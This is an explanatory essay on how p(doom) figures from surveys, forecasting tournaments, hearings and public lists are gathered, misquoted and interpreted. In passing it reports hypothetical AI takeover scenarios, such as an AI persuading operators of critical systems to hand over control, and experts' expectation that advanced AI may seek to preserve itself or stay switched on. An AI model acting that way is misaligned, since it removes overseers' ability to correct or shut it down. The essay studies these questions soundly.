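Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% between long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Assuming that such machines exist ought to raise the estimate, but the mean is well below the 16.2% that people gave without that assumption. The format may explain the gap, because respondents had to take every point they gave to disaster from another outcome.

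In answer to this question, about 68% of respondents also said that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Readers of a list therefore can't tell from a p(doom) of 10% whether someone is hopeful about AI.

### Objections to the survey

Because 85% of the researchers didn't reply, the results could be skewed toward people who already feared AI. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds to this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the last page, so few quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought "little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone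 else.

That last comparison is strong evidence that an excess of worried people didn't produce the headline figure. It is weaker evidence about researchers who find the subject silly and delete the email, since people who have thought little about AI risk but still spend 15 minutes on a survey may differ from those who don't. Grace accepts that some people stay away because of their opinions but thinks there are too few to matter. In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't taken part. Only 12 did, too few to settle the question, and two of those cited their opinions.

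Response rates also varied by group. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so more replies from them would raise the risk figures.

People who write "5%" may mean something far smaller. In a 2023 study, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the ordinary way. The same reduction would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

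Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5%. If 5% stands for a tiny fraction, it is also hard to see what people who answered 10% or 50% meant. She adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures, though if the theory were right, more thought should have led them to tiny ones. These are good replies for AI researchers, who are used to probabilities, but they don't show which way of asking gives more accurate answers, and Grace doesn't claim that they do.

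The survey's 5% median is for a question that combines human extinction with permanent disempowerment, and some respondents' written comments mentioned disasters other than extinction. People often misquote the 5% as the median for extinction alone.

### What changed by December 2024

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

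On the general question, which sets no deadline, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* also gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. According to Hanania, a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher. The 2024 median is still half the median in Wikipedia's table.

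The median p(doom) among researchers doubled, but that overstates how much their opinions changed. People like round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. If 45 people in 100 answer 10% or more, the median is below 10%, but if 51 do, it is 10%. In 2023 the share answering 10% or more was between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question. In 2024, with all three wordings combined, it was 51%. The mean moved by about two percentage points, which gives a better idea of how much opinion changed.

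Even that small rise may not mean that researchers changed their minds. The 2024 organisers invited researchers who had published in 2023, a year later than the previous group, and a smaller share of them replied. Portfolio also reports that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, so they predate the events that alarmed the public in the summer of 2026.

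### Forecasters and smaller catastrophes

AI researchers are experts in AI but have no special skill at prediction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought both kinds of expertise together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included specialists in particular risks and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of accurate short-range predictions. They spent several months trying to persuade one another.

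The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The AI specialists' median was 3%, about eight times higher. The specialists gave 12% for an AI catastrophe by the same date, four times their figure for extinction. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

Both groups gave lower extinction figures than the 5% that AI researchers gave for the next 100 years, but the researchers' question included disempowerment, so the results are compatible. The tournament's samples were also far smaller, and its participants had volunteered for months of work on the subject.

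Reports of the tournament often give only half of the result. PauseAI's ladder lists the superforecasters and mentions the specialists in a note. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an Australian trade report, gives the specialists' figure, "near 3 per cent", as the tournament's estimate and omits the superforecasters. A compiler who includes one figure should include the other, since the gap between them is the main result.

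In the spring of 2026 the same institute returned to the subject with its standing panel on AI. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek, experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public on the panel make specific numerical predictions about AI, and the institute later measures their accuracy. One question was about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. Bloomberg's own answer to whether AI will kill everyone was "probably not", although it thought the odds worryingly high.

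The panel helps readers interpret lists of famous people because it compares them with less famous people. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress in AI than the heads of the leading laboratories do. Several of those heads appear in the p(doom) lists, and part of their concern may come from expecting powerful AI sooner.

Estimates of catastrophic risk can be large when the threshold for catastrophe is low. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. IDM reports that catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. When they assumed that people would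 take cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, unemployment and inequality, and the concentration of power.

This study's figure of "over 10% by 2030" looks more alarming than Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade", but Hubinger was talking about the death of everyone, while the study's figure is for losses on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which cost more than $100 billion. People will be able to check in 2031 whether such losses occurred, although they may argue about whether AI caused them. No one would be alive to check a correct forecast of extinction.

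### Asking AI models

Researchers have also put the 2023 question to AI systems. The 2026 paper *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* covers 241 models from 33 developers, with each model asked five times. The models' estimates averaged 10.2%. Among the human researchers who answered the question, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

The paper cautions that the models' answers are not independent judgements. They probably echo the choices developers made in training and the training data, which include published expert polls. People often repeat the surveys' 5% and the lists' 10% and 20% in the text that models learn from, so a p(doom) list that added a row for "AI models, 10%" would count some of its own entries twice.

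### Why the answers differ

None of these surveys explains why one researcher answers 1% and another 50%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out by asking 111 AI professionals how strongly they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

The answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw future AI as a tool that its users can control, and tended to agree that AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. People in the second saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control, and tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Field's result supports grouping people by their reasons, as Leiss and Smith do, though two groups may be enough.

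At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with two statements that seem to conflict, since 43% agreed that the risks are "generally overstated" and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Someone who agreed with both might reasonably give a p(doom) of 2% and still want more safety research, but a row in a table would make them look indifferent.

The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. For example, many hadn't heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that explaining such concepts better is the place to start. That may be right, but people who aren't worried have little reason to read about safety, so their lack of worry could explain their lack of knowledge. The figures on familiarity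 are also inconsistent, since the summary says 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, while the full table implies at least 37%.

The survey's main weakness is its sample. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through a fellowship in AI safety. Their average answers differ sharply from everyone else's, but ten people, mostly from one programme, can't represent safety researchers in general.

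### What lists and surveys each leave out

Surveys don't show who gave which answer. Readers learn that a quarter of researchers put the risk at 25% or higher, but not whether any of them run a laboratory, have since changed their minds, or could defend the figure if challenged. Lists can show all of that. When a company's chief executive gives a 25% chance of disaster, it matters who said it, and averaging the answer with a thousand others would hide that.

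Lists also preserve people's words, which don't fit in a box on a survey form. By early October 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research had published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

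Palisade's organisers admit that the group isn't representative. They approached people through their own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Public lists have the same selection effects. Only a survey can measure them, because only a survey records how many people were asked and how many didn't answer. Even a proper questionnaire can't correct for who turned up, as with the Harvard audience, whose median was in the 40–60% band.

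Surveys can also cover respondents' views on questions other than p(doom). In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers said they would be most optimistic with faster progress in AI over the next five years, 29% with the current pace and 34% with slower progress. So even researchers who agreed that the risk is real disagreed about what to do. More were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%). Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely, though a person can think extinction is 10% likely and still worry more about something else.

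Surveys of conference authors reach thousands of little-known researchers, but too few people from the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. Public lists include many of those companies' leaders and almost no ordinary researchers. A compiler can make up for much of this by putting the most closely matching survey beside the list, with its question, sample size, response rate and date.

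## Quoting a list without claiming a consensus

Most people who cite a p(doom) list have room for only a sentence or two, so they write "experts say" or "AI leaders estimate" and add a percentage. This wording makes it sound as if a profession had studied a single question and reported a finding, when each entry was one person's answer to a particular question. Even careful writers do this when they shorten a list.

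### Nine scenarios in an economics paper

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner used figures from PauseAI's page to label nine scenarios. Each scenario has four probabilities: that AI able to do all human work arrives (p₁), that it takes over decisions from people (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that its goals start out right but nobody can correct them when circumstances change (p₄). Doom follows from either kind of bad goal:

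p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner guessed the four values to match each person's total. In Elon Musk's scenario, AI is certain to arrive and has an 80% chance of taking over, but bad goals are unlikely (10% for each kind), which gives 15%. Dario Amodei's scenario gives about 20%, with a takeover much less likely (30%) and bad goals more likely. The two men may never have thought in these terms. Growiec and Prettner call the values illustrations, tell readers not to attribute them to the people named, and decline to predict p(doom) themselves.

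Their main result doesn't depend on the list. They ask how much risk of extinction a planner acting for all of humanity would accept in return for much faster economic growth. W₀ is the value of a future without an AI takeover, and W is the value of a future in which AI takes over and serves people well. If a takeover has a probability p of killing everyone at once, its expected value is (1 − p)W. The planner breaks even when this equals W₀, which gives p = 1 − W₀/W.

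With growth of 30% a year after a takeover, a 3% discount rate and a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept a risk of at most 0.28%. *Risk aversion* here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At 1.5, wealth can improve life only up to a limit, so even enormous growth can't make up for much danger. At 1 there is no limit, and the planner would accept a risk of 45%. Growiec and Prettner think values above 1 are realistic for individuals, but they admit that applying them to the survival of humanity is "uncharted territory". Changing the risk aversion from 1 to 1.5 affects the result far more than replacing Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20% with Musk's 15%.

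The list has more influence on their discussion, which is less careful. They write that experts and technology leaders have repeatedly given figures above 10% for the next 25 to 75 years, but their table has no time horizons, and most of the people on the lists never stated one. They also group Sam Altman with Amodei and Musk as leaders who have given estimates of about 10–25%, but Altman's entry in Wikipedia's table is based on a remark that didn't include a number.

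They also claim that even on Yann LeCun's very low estimate, a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk. LeCun's scenario in their table has a total risk of 0.01%, mostly because a takeover is very unlikely in it. Their calculation of what the planner would give up leaves out p₁ and p₂, as if the takeover had already happened, and keeps only the two 1% chances of bad goals. This raises the risk to about 2%, 200 times LeCun's figure.

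With 0.01%, a risk aversion of 1 and the other settings as above, the same formula gives about 0.2% of consumption a year instead of about 25%. For the United States alone that is still nearly $40 billion a year, and Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. So their conclusion that society spends too little still holds after the correction, at least on their assumptions about growth and welfare. But writers who say economists have shown that LeCun's own estimate justifies spending a tenth of consumption are repeating a mistake.

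### Twelve names in a textbook

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, has an appendix that lists figures for twelve named people as "expert estimates", citing Wikipedia, PauseAI and Field's paper on why experts disagree. The twelve include Musk, the investor Marc Andreessen and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin. The appendix lists Holden Karnofsky at 50%, although he never gave that as his own estimate.

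The same passage cites the 2023 survey of AI researchers for a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years. It omits the median, which was 5%, and doesn't mention that the question also covered permanent disempowerment. A student who reads only the appendix would think the average researcher puts the chance of extinction over that period at about one in seven.

Grey and Segerie caution that many of the people behind the figures gave no time frame, that they meant different things by "doom", and that their estimates depend heavily on assumptions about AI progress, the difficulty of alignment and how institutions will respond. They still conclude that the scenarios "deserve serious attention rather than dismissal as science fiction", because knowledgeable people, including people who built the systems, give catastrophe a substantial probability.

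This conclusion holds despite the caveats because it requires only that some well-informed people take the danger seriously. The survey's 5% would have supported it just as well. The caveats would rule out a stronger claim, such as that experts put the risk at 20%, the median of the twelve estimates when each range is counted at its midpoint. Grey and Segerie don't make that claim, but they do call the estimates important inputs for setting priorities and policy. That is harder to defend, because ranking AI against pandemics or nuclear war requires figures for the same outcome over the same period.

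### Collections of warnings

On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the news site Zeteo published *The AI Apocalypse?*, whose full headline included "9 AI Experts Warning It Could Kill Us All Very Soon". The headline accurately reflects how the editors chose the nine, since all of them, including Coxon, had spoken out in the previous 72 hours. The article would mislead only a reader who took it as a representative sample of opinion.

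The posts are less uniform than the headline. Evan Hubinger gave a probability and a ten-year deadline. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know "what my probabilities are on literal extinction", though he thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Anna Wang of Anthropic made a judgement about the state of research, writing that there was no viable scientific plan for AI that improves itself. She added that the worry was common among her peers, so her post partly reports other people's opinions, and some of those people may have posted too. Zeteo also reported Geoffrey Hinton as calling a 10% chance of extinction "reasonable", which is slightly stronger than his own "not unreasonable".

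The posts' timestamps show that Hubinger answered Coxon after 83 minutes, Wolfe quoted Hubinger a little over three hours later, and Wang quoted Coxon that afternoon. This doesn't mean that they got their beliefs from Coxon. Hubinger had worked on the problem for years and probably held much the same view the week before. But Coxon's post prompted them to speak publicly at about the same time, while colleagues who thought he was exaggerating had little reason to post, and an article about warnings wouldn't include them.

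International Business Times chose Hinton, Bengio, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Coxon and Hubinger. Its article describes Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's "greater than 10%", Amodei's 10–25% and Yudkowsky's near-certainty as "different numbers on the same claim", namely that the default path isn't safe. But Amodei's range was for a catastrophe to civilisation, and the article gives no deadline for it, while Hubinger's figure was for everyone dying within ten years. Hinton seems to have been agreeing with Hubinger's number, so two of the four may be a single estimate. The article ends by saying that all five experts say 10% in a decade is enough to treat extinction as a "design constraint", but none of the quotations mentions a design constraint.

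The same article gives readers reasons to doubt its summary, but someone who quotes only the headline leaves them out. It includes Hinton's "wild guess" remark, a similar objection from LeCun, and a statement from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, that today's systems can't take control of humanity. It also reports that the five want different policies, from Bengio's limits on deploying certain models to Yudkowsky's complete halt.

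The political science newsletter Hegemon called that week's figures a "bidding war over the doomsday odds", with Hubinger's 10% as the opening bet, followed by Hinton, Musk and Amodei. The joke fits the coverage but gets the order wrong. Musk and Amodei had given their figures long before Hubinger's post, and reporters repeated them alongside it. Old estimates next to a new one can look like a sudden rise in alarm even when most of the people quoted haven't said anything new.

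### The New York hearing

On 5 October 2026, all 51 members of the New York City Council met to consider a set of AI bills and questioned four companies under oath. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026) names the witnesses as Logan Graham of Anthropic, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta. Graham leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, and the other three work on policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to testify only after the council threatened to subpoena them.

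Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each of them to quantify the risk from AI in "the worst-case catastrophic scenario". KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) has the longest version of Dwyer's answer, which began with "I don't know". She then said it didn't matter whether the chance of something catastrophic going wrong was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable." In her view, companies shouldn't train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the commitment to safety mattered, not the percentage. Menin later concluded that no company there could quantify the risk of something cataclysmic, and called the answers "troubling at best".

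Dwyer's answer makes sense if the highest acceptable risk is below 1%. A planner with Growiec and Prettner's preferred settings, who would accept 0.28% at most, would refuse to build the AI at all three of her percentages, so the difference between them doesn't matter for that decision. (With a risk aversion of 1, the same planner would go ahead at all three.) But OpenAI is still building more powerful AI. Either it believes that the risk from its work is far below 1%, or it is running a risk that its own witness called unacceptable. With a number, the council would have known which, so Menin had good reason to press for one. But she would have got another guess, because her question didn't specify an outcome, a deadline or a condition.

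A careless compiler could list Dwyer's answer as "1–20%", repeating the mistake Wikipedia's editors made with Karnofsky's range. The correct entry is "no figure given", with her words beside it. Those words need checking against a recording, because Dugan's Wall Street Journal report has her speaking of the chance that something catastrophic "will work", while KSAT has "will go wrong". KSAT's version is almost certainly right.

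The lists include figures for Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and one of its senior researchers, Hubinger. These don't contradict Menin's conclusion that no company could quantify the risk, because they are personal beliefs, whereas Graham was testifying for the company. A writer who reports Amodei's figure as "Anthropic estimates" attributes to the company an estimate that Graham, under oath, did not give.

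The former employees who testified were more willing to give numbers. Coxon said that on the current path humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. According to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026), the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Daniel Kokotajlo, who is on Wikipedia's list at 70–80%, testified under subpoena. A list made from the hearing would therefore have high figures for the critics and blanks for the companies. With the blanks deleted, it would suggest that everyone who testified about the risk put it at one in three or higher.

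### Many figures, few independent opinions

Similar estimates from twenty people are much stronger evidence than one person's estimate only if the twenty reached them independently. But the people on p(doom) lists read the same books and essays, appear on the same podcasts and often work together. Of the 39 people in Wikipedia's table, four (Amodei, Hubinger, Jan Leike and Benjamin Mann) work at Anthropic or helped to found it, and at least five others have worked at OpenAI.

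Some people on these lists openly take one another's views into account, as Hinton does when he lowers his figure and Roman Yampolskiy does when he adds nines to his. The sceptics aren't independent either, since many of them rely on the same few arguments about what present AI systems lack.

Statisticians have a formula for how much this matters. Suppose that each person's figure differs from the one that the available evidence best supports, and that the error has two parts. One part is shared with everybody else on the list, perhaps because they all rely on the same flawed argument. The other part is the person's own. Averaging many figures makes people's own errors cancel out, because some are too high and others too low, but it leaves the shared error untouched. The *correlation*, r, is the shared part's fraction of the total, measured in squared errors. If r is the same for every pair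 of people, n figures are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Wikipedia's table has 37 usable figures. If r is 0.3, the table would carry about as much information as three independent estimates, since 37 ÷ (1 + 36 × 0.3) is about 3.1.

| Assumed correlation (r) | 37 figures are worth | 74 figures are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
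| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows how little a compiler gains by doubling the length of the list. However many names the compiler adds, the effective number can't rise above 1/r, which is 3.3 when r is 0.3. Adding one person who approached the question differently could help more than adding another dozen from the same circle.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption made for the example. It can't be measured in the usual way, by comparing people's past errors, because there has been no AI catastrophe to check their estimates against. The formula also assumes the same correlation for every pair, although Hubinger and Leike, who work on the same problem at the same company, surely have more in common than Hubinger and Andreessen. The wide spread of the figures doesn't prove that the correlation is low, because a list that runs from 0% to nearly 100%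 can still be too high or too low on average if most of the people share an error.

Correlation between estimates should lower confidence in their median, but it doesn't change the median itself. A median of 20% from 37 people is still 20% even if their estimates are only as informative as three independent ones. If a typical person's error were 30 percentage points, the average of 37 independent estimates would typically be off by about 5 points. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, it would be off by about 17.

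### Disagreement is not ignorance

Some readers make the opposite mistake and decide that figures so far apart mean nothing. Hanania argued that people can generally trust an expert consensus, but that surveys of AI researchers show that "the field can't agree on anything". That overstates the disagreement even in the December 2024 survey he cites, in which about three-quarters of the researchers put the risk at 1% or more, and about three-quarters put it at 25% or less.

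Whether the remaining disagreement matters depends on how much risk someone will accept. At least three-quarters of the researchers gave estimates that would lead someone who refuses any risk above 0.28% to say no, and at least three-quarters gave estimates that would lead someone willing to accept 45% to say yes. The disagreement is an obstacle for people whose limit is between about 1% and 25%, because the experts are divided over whether the risk exceeds it. Those people still can't treat the risk as zero. If two equally trustworthy mechanics put the chance that a car's brakes will fail at 1% and 19%, a driver who weighs them equally should work with 10%, because ignoring both would mean acting as if the chance were lower than either estimate.

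Setting aside expert estimates doesn't produce a neutral number either. One of Growiec and Prettner's nine scenarios, "Radically Agnostic", sets all four probabilities at 50%, which gives a total of 19%, and they match this with Bengio's figure. But the total depends on how many steps the model has. If they had split the takeover into two steps, such as AI attempting it and then succeeding, and had given each a 50% chance, the total would have been about 9%. The result therefore reflects the structure of the model more than it reflects anything about AI.

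Low figures can also mislead people who use them to argue against regulation. One of Hanania's readers pointed out that optimistic forecasters may expect governments to restrict the technology. If so, their low figures are partly predictions that regulation will happen, and anyone who cites them against regulation is arguing for removing what made them low. The "under 1%" from 15, for example, is based on the explicit assumption that people will intervene.

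Hegemon, which accepts p(doom) figures only as levels of confidence, argues that even tiny odds are worth discussing when the consequences are so large. This is a fair answer to people who dismiss the subject because the figures vary, but a weak reason to cite a p(doom) list, since the argument works whatever the figures are.

### Wording

A sentence that reports a list fairly names the people or the group, says how many there were, and gives the outcome and deadline if the speakers stated them. If it includes an average, it also says that the people answered different questions. It leaves out "experts agree" and "independently", which a list can't support. These pairs apply the advice to the cases above:

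| Overstated | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Experts put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 20%. | Wikipedia lists usable figures from 37 well-known people, with a median of 20%, but they had different outcomes and deadlines in mind. |
| Tech leaders such as Altman, Amodei and Musk put the risk at 10–25%. | Amodei has said 10–25% and Musk 10–30%, while Altman has called the risk "big enough to take seriously" without giving a number. |
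| Nine experts agree that AI could kill us all very soon. | Zeteo collected warnings from nine AI researchers and executives, one of whom wrote that he didn't know his probability of extinction. |
| Hubinger and Hinton independently arrived at 10%. | Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, and Hinton, interviewed soon afterwards, called 10% a not unreasonable estimate. |
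| A former Anthropic researcher testified that human extinction is more likely than not. | Coxon testified that humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. |
| OpenAI told New York that the risk of catastrophe is between 1% and 20%. | Asked to quantify the worst case, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said that she didn't know and that 1%, 10% and 20% were all unacceptable. |
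| Experts disagree so much that nobody knows whether AI is dangerous. | In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25% for human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. |

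## Judging whether the numbers are evidence of risk

A p(doom) list can accurately record what people believe and still be a poor guide to how dangerous AI is. If someone asked the passengers on a plane for their chance of dying in a crash, the answers would show how nervous they were. But the passengers would probably give the same answers on a badly maintained plane as on a well-maintained one, so nobody could learn about the plane's condition from their answers. The maintenance crew's answers would be more useful, because the crew would worry more about a plane in bad condition.

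A list of p(doom) estimates is evidence about the size of the risk from AI only to the extent that the people on it would have given different figures if the risk had been different.

### Three ways to justify a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who think nobody has special knowledge of AI extinction, argued in detail against the figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They reissued the essay in October 2026 because they thought p(doom) was influencing public debate more than ever. They begin by arguing that if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, listeners would ask how they knew and would not accept the number alone as evidence. They say a forecaster can answer that question in only three ways.

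One way to justify a probability is to point to past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of a *reference class* of similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The choice is harder in politics. Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasters for twenty years, noted that a Greek exit from the euro could be grouped with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone judge whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

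A forecaster can also use a model. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists can estimate the chance that one will. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. AI risk depends on what engineers invent and how governments react, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

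A commenter on the essay added another difference. Scientists can calculate the asteroid risk if nobody acts, then work out how much a defence would reduce it. AI risk has no obvious equivalent starting point. AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions.

The remaining basis for the estimates is personal judgement, backed by a good record on other questions. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had to write down their reasons, which Narayanan and Kapoor found to be mostly speculation that anyone might come up with. For example, an AI might talk the operators of critical systems into handing over control, or cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. A strong record might still be a reason to trust the forecasters' hunches, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue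 that no such record can exist for extinction, because nobody can check an extinction forecast afterwards. Skill at predicting elections also may not extend to AI.

### Can a record reveal exaggerated fears?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster could greatly overestimate the probability of rare disasters and still have an excellent record. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F knows the true probability of every event and always states it. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. The events have true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and F and G forecast different sets of them.

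F is the better forecaster, but G's fault affects only about one question in a hundred and hurts G's score very little each time. Under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, it would take roughly a hundred million questions to give F a 95% chance of finishing ahead of G. Under the Brier score, another common method, it would take about a trillion.

Those totals depend heavily on F and G answering different questions, which makes it easy for luck to hide a small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,100 would be enough to detect the error by counting how many of the events happened. G would have said 1% each time and so expected 11 to happen, but only five or six would have. Tournament organisers could therefore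 detect this kind of error with enough questions about rare events, so the essay goes too far in calling it "simply empirically undetectable". But they would learn only whether someone exaggerates the chance of events such as earthquakes and assassinations, and it would still be doubtful whether skill at forecasting those extends to AI.

Scoring may also push figures upwards. Under the logarithmic score, giving 0% to something that then happens brings an infinite penalty, so Narayanan and Kapoor think it is rational for unsure forecasters to choose the higher end of their range. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the answer with the best expected score is the mean, about 3.4%, although the middle value is 0.1%. It is debatable whether that counts as exaggeration, because 3.4% is also the figure the forecaster should use when deciding how much to spend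 on prevention.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of AI catastrophe to set policy. A government that restricted the release of open AI models, for example, would burden people who might reasonably reject the belief behind the policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would owe those people a justification, and that a hunch isn't enough. Their argument doesn't apply to someone who changes career because of their own p(doom) of 10%, since that doesn't burden others in the same way. They accept that people can put probabilities on one-off events, don't object to academic research that forecasts AI catastrophe, and think companies and individuals may find the results helpful.

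When Narayanan and Kapoor reissued the essay, they added that they weren't accusing forecasters of intending to mislead anyone, though they think the figures are misleading. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its expert panel, and both think numerical forecasts are good in general. They wanted policymakers to understand that no tested method produced the probabilities AI safety campaigners quote, but they weren't trying to stop campaigners from quoting them.

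Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase existential risk. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently say that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. This is a good objection, because the lack of evidence is as much a reason to distrust a claim that the risk is negligible as it is to distrust a p(doom) of 20%. In answer to a related point, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who want to limit others' freedom bear the burden of proof. Someone could accept this view about what governments may do and still be very worried about the risk.

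Their follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), is about the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation. They thought the debate had split between people who believed the warnings and people who took them for hype or a plot to win favourable regulation, and that few had considered that the warnings might be sincere but wrong.

They agree with the campaigners that governments prepare badly for disasters. In 2019 an international panel warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1–2 per person a year. Since 2009 at least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations on pandemics, most of which were never carried out. Pandemic planners had the past cases that AI forecasters lack, and governments still did little, so better evidence may not be enough to change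 policy.

### A good record on elections

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar argument about records, starting with a probability that people could check. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure by mistake, anyone with the same records could have corrected him.

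Superforecasters have no records like Graunt's for a ceasefire in a particular war, but we can check their figures against the results of their past forecasts. If a forecaster has said 17% about hundreds of different events and roughly 17% of them happened, the forecaster is *calibrated*, and a new 17% deserves some trust. The Cosmos Institute argues that people become calibrated on questions with short deadlines, a history of similar events and a chance to learn from their mistakes. P(doom) has none of these, so we can't judge someone's p(doom) by their record on elections.

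Some of the habits that help superforecasters predict elections, such as looking for evidence against their own views, ought to help with AI too. But no one can be sure how much, and a list compiler who gives superforecasters' estimates extra weight is assuming that these habits help a lot.

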